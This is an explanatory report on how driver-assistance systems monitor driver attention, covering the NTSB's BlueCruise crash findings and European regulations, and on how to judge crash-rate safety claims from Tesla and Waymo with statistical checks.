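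The NTSB uses "overreliance" to describe drivers not monitoring the automation properly or using it in situations it wasn't designed for. But even a driver who distrusts the system can lose vigilance, because people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. Jennifer Homendy, speaking as NTSB chair in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, mentioned a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it. In a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

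Studies on real roads suggest that drivers become less attentive as they get used to driver assistance. Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, followed 20 drivers for about a month. Ten of them had a Volvo that could keep itself in the centre of its lane. By the end, these ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they had been at the start. The sample is small, but the drivers knew that cameras were recording them, which probably made them behave better than usual.

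Drivers also learn how to satisfy the monitoring. In another IIHS and MIT study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot, its older Level 2 system, for about 12,000 miles. According to the NTSB, they received a warning to put their hands on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. Homendy said drivers in this research learned the sequence of warnings and found times when they could do other things. So if a manufacturer reports that its customers respond to warnings faster after a month, an assessor should not assume they are watching the road more.

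Some drivers misunderstand their role. When IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, the share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to just over half, depending on the system. All three systems required the same supervision, so design and marketing probably explain much of the difference.

### How a car judges attention

The oldest kind of driver monitoring measures force on the steering wheel. That force is weak evidence that the driver is watching the road, and a weight hung on the wheel can register as a hand. A Tesla in a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016 had been using Autopilot for 37 minutes before the crash, but its sensor had detected force from the driver for only 25 seconds in total.

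Newer cars point a camera at the driver's face, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates where the eyes are pointing, assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, mirrors or central display, and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. Some systems also use head position and closed eyelids. Dark glasses may hide the eyes, so the system has to rely on the head, which can stay upright while the driver dozes.

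UNECE's Regulation 171 requires supervised cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. In the original version, a car travelling faster than 10 km/h must respond to a driver who keeps looking away within the following times. The distances are for a car travelling at 130 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
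| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more intensely, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

If the driver's hands leave the wheel, the car must ask for them back within five seconds, or ten if it can confirm the driver is still looking at the road. It must make that request more insistent within another ten seconds. A manufacturer may have the car warn sooner or skip directly to a later step. If the car starts an emergency stop more than once because the driver does not respond, it must block the driver from using the system for the rest of the journey.

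The original version left sections blank for hands-off rules, and later amendments have begun to fill them in. A proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars approved under the 01 series omit hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. The camera would then be the main check on the driver's attention.

The timer's effectiveness depends on both how long it runs and how it resets. Regulation 171 allows a car to count the driver as visually engaged again after they look at the road for a "sufficient duration", which must be at least 0.2 seconds. It also requires a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. The car might require a longer look at the road before resetting the timer, or warn the driver immediately, but the regulation doesn't specify how many short glances away should trigger this response.

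To earn top ratings from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, a car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for more than three seconds. It must also detect when glances away add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period, a count that resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The car must recognise phone use too, including when the driver holds the phone at the top of the steering wheel.

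In March 2024, IIHS published ratings of the safeguards on 14 Level 2 systems, covering driver monitoring, warnings and emergency procedures. It rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (ETSC, 2024). The ratings show that many systems lacked safeguards that were already available, but they do not measure how often drivers miss a hazard.

### The BlueCruise crashes

The two fatal Ford crashes of 2024 show that a driver-monitoring system can work as designed and still fail to keep the driver watching the road. The NTSB's final report gives the most detailed account.

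In San Antonio, the Ford hit the stationary Honda at 74.7 mph. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to avoid needless braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking could still act, but only if the camera and radar data together indicated a hazard with high confidence. Ford told investigators it would not expect such systems to reach that confidence in these conditions. Safety therefore depended on the driver, although the owner's manual did not specifically explain that above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles.

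The road was straight and had street lighting. A driver could have seen the Honda from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, if no other vehicle blocked the view. The driver of the Chevrolet ahead changed lanes without swerving violently. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver also had enough opportunity to see the Honda and at least begin to avoid it.

He was following directions to a charging station on the car's central display. The monitoring system warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash, and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds, he looked at:

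- the display for 1.4 seconds
- the road for 0.4 seconds
- the display for 1.6 seconds
- the road for 0.4 seconds
- the display for 1 second
- the road for 0.2 seconds.

BlueCruise gave its first warning after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds reset the timer. Each of this driver's brief glances at the road was long enough to prevent a warning. The system classed him as attentive throughout the five seconds, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

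The second warning came early enough to prevent the crash, when the Ford was about 267 metres from the Honda. If the driver had taken two seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s², he would have stopped in about 147 metres. The warning probably made him look up, since he had to do so to clear it, but it didn't keep his eyes on the road.

A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007) helps explain why brief glances were not enough. Hazards appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a collision would occur. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often. The participants were driving manually, so the study shows the risk of looking away even without automation.

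The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another car swerved around them. The Ford then hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra died, bringing the number of deaths in the two crashes to three. As in San Antonio, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision.

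The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. An image taken two seconds before impact showed her facing forward with her eyes open, but holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar Ford and had him look at a phone held above the wheel. The system recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera was on the steering column, facing the driver, so it couldn't see a phone between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

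The test shows that the system would have let the driver use a phone in this way, but not that she was using one. Her phone records contained no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone itself. The NTSB also estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. The Ford's camera was not designed to detect impairment or drowsiness, so it would have missed any impairment from alcohol even if it had judged perfectly where she was looking.

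Overreliance is a more convincing explanation in San Antonio. Drivers also look at maps when driving manually, but few would look away for half of a 30-second period at motorway speed if they had to steer.

Ford's system gives a first warning after five seconds and a stronger one three seconds later, and takes 0.2 seconds to reset. These times would all fit the limits in the original Regulation 171, so a European assessor who checked only the timers could approve a system that allowed the glances recorded in San Antonio. The requirement to have a strategy for repeated short glances should prevent this, but only if the assessor tests the strategy with realistic glance patterns.

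### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. It said the monitoring should add up short glances over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time warnings to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. The NTSB also asked Ford to make these changes in its new vehicles.

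Other recommendations concern the design of the whole system. The NTSB wants Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit how far the cruise control can exceed the speed limit. It also asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for all manufacturers, covering maximum speeds and ways to keep drivers engaged "by design". To deal with drunk drivers, it repeated an earlier call for new cars to detect alcohol impairment and to prevent or limit driving. (Two further recommendations deal with missing crash data.)

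A car can be designed to engage drivers by letting them share the steering. If it yields to light pressure on the wheel and holds the centre of the lane less precisely, the driver has a reason to keep steering. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) which found that this improves engagement, but it works only when drivers have their hands on the wheel. A manufacturer that offers hands-off driving therefore has to rely more on the driver-monitoring camera.

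The US has been slow to develop a standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to work together on performance standards. NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that SAE International had shown little interest, but that the agency had enough expertise to develop standards alone. The EU has required a distraction warning system in all new cars since July 2026.

Stricter warnings might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. Under Euro NCAP's rule, the driver's last three looks at the road would have been too short to reset the count. But he might have looked at the road for two full seconds shortly before those looks, which would have reset it. He had also ignored the point of two warnings and could have done the same with a third. Better monitoring reduces how long drivers look away, but the manufacturer still needs evidence of what drivers do after a warning.

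### Drivers asleep at the wheel

Monitoring also has to work when people deliberately try to defeat it. On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from 2026, according to *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026). Krishnamoorthi wanted NHTSA to ensure that manufacturers prevent foreseeable misuse.

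Tesla's monitoring tracks the driver's eyes, head movements and steering. Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that owners had defeated it with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves placed in front of the camera. One owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." Police in California had also issued 13 citations.

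Krishnamoorthi asked whether the camera still works when a driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens, and requested answers by 30 September. He also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". A drowsy driver needs to stop and rest, and inviting them to use a system that requires constant supervision could easily encourage them to keep driving.

The videos can't show how common sleeping is, because nobody knows how many journeys they were drawn from, and people may have staged some of them to attract viewers. But even one genuine video of a driver sleeping for several minutes would disprove a claim that the monitoring reliably detects sleep. An assessor could test the same tricks on a track, with a second person ready to brake. The assessor should record how long each trick works, because a doll's head that defeats the camera for ten seconds is much less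 dangerous than one that defeats it for an hour.

### Whether a camera can replace hands on the wheel

Carmakers argue that hands-off driving is no more dangerous than hands-on driving when a camera monitors the driver. This matters for exemptions under the EU's Article 39, for which regulators compare a car with the rules being waived.

According to ETSC's letter, supporters of two proposed exemptions argued in 2024 that a hands-off car that watches the driver's eyes continuously could be at least as safe as one that meets the older steering rules. Those rules, in UN Regulation 79, let drivers take their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds and do not require a car to check where they are looking. Research sponsored by the German car industry had also found that hands-off driving posed no greater risk.

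ETSC replied that the older rules were too weak to serve as a benchmark, and that the industry study had not compared hands-off and hands-on cars with similar cameras. Suppose drivers miss 10% of hazards in a hands-on car without a camera, 8% in a hands-off car with one, and 5% in a hands-on car with one. The carmakers' claim would be true, but in cars with cameras, letting drivers take their hands off the wheel would still raise the share of missed hazards from 5% to 8%. ETSC also noted that participants in the study's road trials had a safety co-driver beside them, which would discourage anyone from picking up a phone.

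ETSC is right that the study needed a better comparison. But under Article 39, a system only has to provide as much safety as the waived rule, even if that rule is weak, so the carmakers' comparison could still satisfy the law. That argument has become harder to make since Regulation 171 began requiring hands-on cars to monitor the driver's eyes too.

ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) on the UN rules makes the more basic objection that "looking ahead" does not necessarily mean paying attention. The best evidence for this comes from Trent Victor and colleagues' *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), which reports test-track experiments with 106 drivers who supervised a very reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. That car then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag.

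Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. A camera would have recorded them as attentive, and they saw the obstacle, but they apparently expected the car to deal with it.

This supports ETSC's objection to relying on gaze, but it also weakens the case for hands-on driving as the solution, because having their hands on the wheel did not protect these drivers. Assessors of either kind of system should ask for tests of whether people brake or steer in time. The participants should be ordinary customers who have used the system for weeks and do not know that a hazard is coming.

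### Taking over after looking away

An eyes-off system does not need its driver to notice obstacles, but its manufacturer has to prove that the system can tell whether the driver is available to take over. Under Regulation 157, the car checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the controls. If it has not confirmed the driver's availability by at least two such criteria in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

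The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It may start the manoeuvre immediately if there is a severe failure. The car therefore normally has to keep driving safely for at least ten seconds, but there is no guarantee that the driver will be ready by then.

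In ten seconds, the car travels 264 metres at 95 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another 87 metres to stop from 95 km/h or 163 metres from 130 km/h, for totals of 351 and 524 metres.

Few sensors can reliably detect an obstacle 524 metres away. A car can give the driver this much notice of something on its map, such as the end of the motorway. For planned events like this, the regulation requires the car to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. But if a vehicle is stopped around the next bend, the car has to brake or steer by itself.

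In experiments, most drivers respond within ten seconds, but some do not. Zhang and colleagues' *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, though averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task, and faster in urgent situations or if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

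Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) tested takeover requests without time pressure, with 26 drivers in a simulator at about 70 mph. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, so these results do not show how many people would be late in an emergency.

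The slowest drivers matter much more than the average. Suppose that with one design, every driver takes over in four to eight seconds, with an average of six. With another, 95% of drivers take three seconds and 5% take 15, for an average of 3.6. The second design has the better average, but one driver in 20 misses the ten-second mark, which every driver meets with the first design.

Small experiments are weak evidence that few drivers would respond late. If all 26 people in a study respond within ten seconds, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of similar drivers would take longer. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 people, all responding in time. The study would also have to include older drivers, tired drivers and people who have used the system for months without receiving a request to take over, because volunteers in a simulator usually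 expect something to happen.

Drivers may also need time to drive well again after they take the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 1.2 km in 35 seconds. A manufacturer that measures only how long drivers take to put their hands on the wheel would count these people as successes, even if they drifted towards the next lane. It should also measure steering, braking and whether the driver has noticed nearby traffic.

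Some drivers will always be late to take over, so the car has to remain safe without them. But stopping the car when its driver doesn't respond is also risky. If a fleet issues a million requests to take over each year and drivers fail to answer 1% of them, its cars will stop on motorways 10,000 times a year. Any car that can't reach a hard shoulder will stop in a traffic lane, where the drivers behind may also be inattentive.

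## Using crash statistics as evidence

Tests and driver studies can only predict how often a car will crash, but once enough cars are on the road, their crashes can be counted. In September 2026, Tesla said its supervised system had 4.1 times fewer collisions in Europe than manually driven Teslas. Waymo has published similar comparisons for its robotaxis.

A comparison of crash rates can mislead in two ways. There may be so few crashes that the result is mostly luck, or the journeys may differ in more than who was driving. The first problem is fairly easy to deal with, because the amount that luck could affect the result can be calculated. The second is harder, and a larger sample doesn't fix it.

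### What a crash-free record proves

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at random, at a constant rate of r per mile. Over N miles it will have rN of them on average, and the chance of having none is e^(−rN). The highest rate that is still plausible after a crash-free record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

- e^(−rN) = 0.05
- rN = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or about 3
- r = 3/N

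Under the rule of three, after N miles without an event, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N per mile. The same rule explains why 300 detections out of 300 in the earlier example ruled out a miss rate above about 1%.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, calculates how far automated cars must drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Dividing 3 by the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

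Even a car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so most such cars would fail the test. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. If deaths occur at the expected rate, a car twice as safe would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles, and about six people would have died by then. A car only 10% safer would need more than 20 billion miles. Nobody could confirm from deaths alone that a new car meets RAND's 10% threshold for introducing automated cars, though the threshold may be good policy.

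The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, although any software update can change it.

### Counting less severe crashes

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so gathering enough evidence about them takes less time. The table applies the rule of three to 2018 American figures from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day.

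| Outcome | Rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.13 | 265 million | 4.8 years |
| Injury | 78 | 3.8 million | 26 days |
| Police-reported crash | 208 | 1.4 million | 10 days |

Minor crashes may not predict fatal ones, because the two may have different causes. A self-driving car could have half as many low-speed collisions as a human driver but hit stopped vehicles at 75 mph slightly more often. It might then kill more people even though it crashed less often overall.

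Some manufacturers also count events that aren't crashes. Tesla's *Article 39*, the dashboard of evidence for its European application, includes activations of automatic emergency braking. In North America in 2025, these were 73% to 84% less frequent with the supervised system engaged than in manually driven Teslas. The reduction was largest, at 84%, on local access roads, where serious collisions fell least, by 40%. Emergency braking is therefore a poor guide to how much safer the system is on a given kind of road.

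A count of emergency braking can also miss the worst failures. In San Antonio, the Ford hit the Honda without braking, so the crash would not have appeared in such a count.

### Twelve collisions in Europe

Tesla's 4.1-fold claim covers five countries between April and August 2026. According to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*, cars using the system had three collisions on motorways and nine on other roads, compared with 137 and 490 for manually driven Teslas. Alvarez (2026) gives the distances in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*.

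Twelve collisions is a small count, so the true average for that distance is uncertain. If it were 6.2, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 12 or more collisions. If it were 21.0, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 12 or fewer. The 95% interval for the true average is therefore 6.2 to 21.0. For the three motorway collisions, it is 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing these limits by the distance and comparing the results with the manual rate gives an interval for each ratio.

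| Roads | System engaged | Manual driving | Times fewer collisions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 3 in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km | 5.2 | 1.8 to 25 |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km | 2.8 | 1.5 to 6.1 |
| All | 12 in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 | 2.4 to 8.0 |

(The intervals treat the manual rate as exact. Allowing for luck in the 627 collisions would widen them slightly.)

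Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the overall ratio is too high, because drivers used the system mostly on motorways, where collisions are rarer anyway. Motorways made up 64% of the distance driven with the system engaged and 45% of the distance driven manually. If the manually driven cars had covered the same mix of roads as those using the system, they would have had about 40.5 collisions in 102.1 million km. Dividing by 12 gives a 3.4-fold reduction, with an interval from 1.9 to 6.5.

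Tesla's earlier European figures were weaker evidence, although one looked more impressive. According to EVwire (2026), the system had covered 41.9 million km of motorway without a collision by 26 July, while manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 429.3 million km. zecar reported that Tesla claimed an 8.5-fold advantage on these roads. The manual rate would produce about 8.6 collisions in 41.9 million km, so Tesla seems to have divided by one collision instead of zero. When no collisions are observed, the rule of three sets a 95% upper limit of three expected collisions, which supports only "at least 2.9 times fewer". Four weeks later, the system's total was three collisions.

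The first Dutch figures, which run to 5 June, are even weaker evidence. Alvarez (2026), in *Netherlands*, reported three collisions in 7.0 million km on roads other than motorways, compared with 109 in 152.9 million km of manual driving. Tesla presented this as 1.6 times safer, but the uncertainty interval runs from eight times fewer collisions to nearly twice as many.

Tesla also cites about 994,000 miles of European driving by its own engineering fleet, with no collisions "due to FSD performance". On a similar mix of roads, its customers driving manually would average about one collision over that distance, including those that were someone else's fault, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. Tesla's record is reassuring about gross faults but gives almost no evidence about whether the system is safer than a person.

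### What no interval covers

The intervals allow only for luck. They would be just as narrow if every owner switched the system off in fog.

Tesla acknowledges on the dashboard that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that readers should not treat them "as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". If drivers engage the system on quiet, dry roads and take over in difficult places, the difficult miles and the collisions that happen on them count as manual driving.

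The kind of road is the one factor Tesla does separate. In its American data for 2025, the supervised system had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, and manually driven Teslas with modern safety features had 12,668 in 24.99 billion, a rate 2.5 times as high. Comparing motorways with motorways and other roads with other roads lowers the ratio to 2.1, and matching the dashboard's four classes of road lowers it to 2.0. The remaining difference may be real, but nobody knows how far it would fall if Tesla could also match weather, darkness and traffic.

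Crash rates also depend on the driver, and owners who use the system may be more or less careful than those who don't. Because a human supervises the system, the 12 collisions exclude any that drivers prevented by correcting the car, so they can't be used to estimate how often it would crash without supervision.

The result also depends on which collisions are counted against the system. Tesla counts any collision in which the system was active within the previous five seconds, whoever was at fault. That is better than counting only collisions in which it was active at impact, because drivers often take over just before a collision. But a system can also leave its driver in a bad position ten seconds before a crash. If six of the 627 manual collisions happened that way, counting them against the system would give it 18 collisions and leave 621 manual ones, and the 4.1-fold reduction would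 become 2.7-fold. A longer window would include some collisions that had nothing to do with the system, such as a bump while parking. An assessor should ask for results with both a five-second and a 30-second window.

More worryingly, Tesla's definition of a collision may leave out crashes that kill pedestrians. Tesla calls a collision major if it fires an airbag or another restraint that can't be reused, and minor if it fires none but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses only about 2 km/h from the impact, so the collision may not count unless it fires a restraint. A regulator would need police or hospital records to find such cases.

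Tesla could avoid some of these problems by comparing all collisions in the same cars before and after their owners got the system, regardless of whether it was on at the time. Switching it off in fog would then no longer change how a collision is counted. The effect would look smaller, because people use the system for only part of their driving. If it halved collisions on half the miles, the total would fall by a quarter. But the comparison would better show a regulator whether approval makes the roads safer.

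American results don't settle the European question either. According to the dashboard, Teslas using the system on North American motorways had 0.118 major collisions per million miles, while manually driven Teslas on European motorways had 0.117. Tesla's summary claims better point estimates than European manual driving on every class of road, but its own table contradicts this for motorways. European motorways are safer to begin with, so the system might still reduce collisions there, but the American results don't show that it would.

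### Tesla's American claims

Tesla's best-known safety claims compare its system with the average American driver, and the dispute over them is about that benchmark. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. With that many collisions, chance could shift the rate by about 7% either way.

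An investigation Reuters published in May 2026 found several invalid comparisons in these statistics. Kirkham and Mannes summarised the main ones that June in *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. Tesla had compared its rate of airbag crashes with an American rate that included far less severe crashes. It had also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older than the average Tesla.

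According to Tesla's website, this benchmark starts with a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed away, and counts every vehicle involved. Suppose two cars collide and neither's airbags deploy, but one is towed away and the other is driven home with a dented door. Both count against the average American driver, though neither would have counted as a major collision if both had been Teslas.

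Tesla had no comparable national figure for minor collisions, so it took the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars and applied it to the American estimate. It split the benchmark between motorways and other roads in a similar way. The benchmark for minor collisions therefore uses no count of minor collisions in other makes of car, so it adds little independent evidence.

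Crash comparisons depend heavily on the age of the cars. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) gives motorway figures of one major collision every 8.9 million miles with Tesla's system engaged, every 5 million miles for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features, and every 1.5 million miles for the average American vehicle. By these figures, Teslas using the system travel 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle, but only 1.8 times as far as similar Teslas driven manually.

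Tesla's dashboard supports the same point. On American motorways, manually driven Teslas built before the company added active safety features had three times as many major collisions per mile as manually driven newer ones. Newer equipment, different owners and different journeys can therefore produce a threefold difference even when nobody is using the supervised system.

Tesla says tow-away crashes are the closest available match to its major collisions, since most crashes in the broader federal sample involve only property damage and the fatal-crash records cover only the most severe cases. It acknowledges that its assumptions could push the American average up or down, and that some could work against Tesla because many crashes are never reported to the police. Tesla regards the comparison between its own cars as the most direct, and calls the benefit "clear and undeniable".

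The comparison between Teslas is much better than the one with the American average, but "undeniable" is too strong for a study that doesn't control for weather or time of day. Koopman's claim that one can conclude "nothing useful" from Tesla's report is also too strong, because the report shows that most of the headline advantage over American drivers disappears when the comparison is with similar cars.

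Tesla still presented these claims to regulators. According to Kirkham and Mannes, it sent RDW a link to its safety report in November 2024. In April 2026 it sent Swedish officials a presentation claiming that cars using the system travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver. Tesla also claimed in the presentation that the system could have saved 32,000 lives, close to six-sevenths of all deaths on American roads in 2025. This estimate assumes that a Tesla replaces every vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles. Tesla did not respond to Reuters. RDW said it does not rely on marketing claims, and the Swedish agency said it looks beyond headline figures.

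On 16 June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they repeat the objections about crash severity and vehicle age and say Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag crashes. They also object to the five-second window, since NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds, and to gaps in the data when a crash destroys the car's communications.

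The first two objections don't affect the comparison between Teslas. The five-second window does, because it determines whether a collision counts as having happened with the system on or off. Missing data from severe crashes matters less in this comparison, since a destroyed modem can't transmit data regardless of whether the system was on. It would distort the ratio only if one group had more crashes of that kind. The missing data matters a great deal when Tesla compares its cars with federal records, which don't depend on the car's modem.

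The senators want NHTSA to require every manufacturer to disclose miles driven, number of vehicles, crash severity, road type and the data behind any safety claim it makes publicly. Outsiders could then do the calculations above for any company, and companies with good results should have little reason to object.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis avoid two of these problems because nobody sits in the driver's seat to correct the car and no owner switches the system off at a difficult junction. But Waymo has no manually driven fleet running the same service, so any safety comparison depends on the human benchmark.

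*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies led by Kristofer Kusano of Waymo. The first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer vehicles in crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer in police-reported crashes. The second, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes fell by 96% (95% interval 87% to 99%). As with Tesla, the results are least certain for the most serious crashes. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse fell by 85%, with an interval from 39% to 99%.

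These studies measure crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A company that counts every crash its cars are in should compare its rate per mile with the rate of crashed vehicles, because comparing it with the rate of crashes would make its cars look worse than they are.

Matching by place can matter even more. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and drive the same distance in each, for an average of four. A robotaxi that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of 5.2. If it has 4.5 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 13% lower than that of human drivers on the same streets, but 12% higher than the city average. For a robotaxi that drove only in the suburbs, a comparison with the city average would make it look safer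 than a comparison with human drivers on the same streets.

Another series of studies, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, uses liability claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the latest study covers 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than a benchmark for human drivers that reflects local postcodes. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage, although it explained much of Tesla's in America.

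The injury figure is based on only two claims, compared with about 26 expected from the benchmark. The confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so the reduction could be anywhere from 72% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

Waymo's benchmarks have weaknesses too. Its first crash study raised the human crash rates to account for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without a correction of that size, an 80% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 71%, so the main result doesn't depend on the correction. Results for property-damage crashes are more sensitive to it, because 60% of those crashes go unreported and the correction multiplies the human rate by 2.5.

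The human benchmarks also include drunk and distracted drivers. If careful drivers crash half as often as average ones, a car that has 80% fewer crashes than average drivers has 60% fewer than careful drivers. That would still meet the British and UN standards on crash rates alone, though it wouldn't rule out a known fault that a careful driver would avoid. A company can suspend its service in a storm, but the benchmark still includes the crashes people have in that storm.

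Waymo employees wrote or helped to write all of these studies, so independent work is valuable even if it covers fewer miles. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. This is close to what the European Commission suggests, because the study compares robotaxis with the service they would replace. David Zipper argued in a January 2026 Bloomberg article, which the senators cite, that it was still unknown whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

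Zipper's doubt is justified for deaths. Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths at the average American rate. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths, the rule of three would only put their rate below 1.5 per 100 million miles, and the national average is about 1.1. The doubt is harder to justify for injuries, because police reports and insurance claims have different flaws and both point to reductions too large for any one known flaw to explain. These results apply to Waymo's cars in the cities where it operates and are not evidence that another company's system is safe.

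### A checklist for crash-rate claims

1. **Find the number of events.** Ten events have a 95% interval from about 5 to 18, and 100 events have one from about 81 to 122. If there were none, use three as the upper limit.
2. **Get both distances, divided by type of road.** Recalculate the benchmark for the roads the automated cars used.
3. **Check that both sides count the same thing.** Airbag crashes need an airbag benchmark, and crashed vehicles need a benchmark in crashed vehicles. Ask whether the count would include a pedestrian.
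4. **Compare cars of similar age and equipment.** A new car should beat a 12-year-old one whoever is driving.
5. **Ask who decided when the system was on.** If drivers did, ask for all collisions in the same cars before and after they got the system.
6. **Vary the time window.** An advantage that disappears when the window grows from five seconds to 30 needs an explanation.
7. **Identify the software version and the place.** Results from an older version or another country need a reason to carry over.
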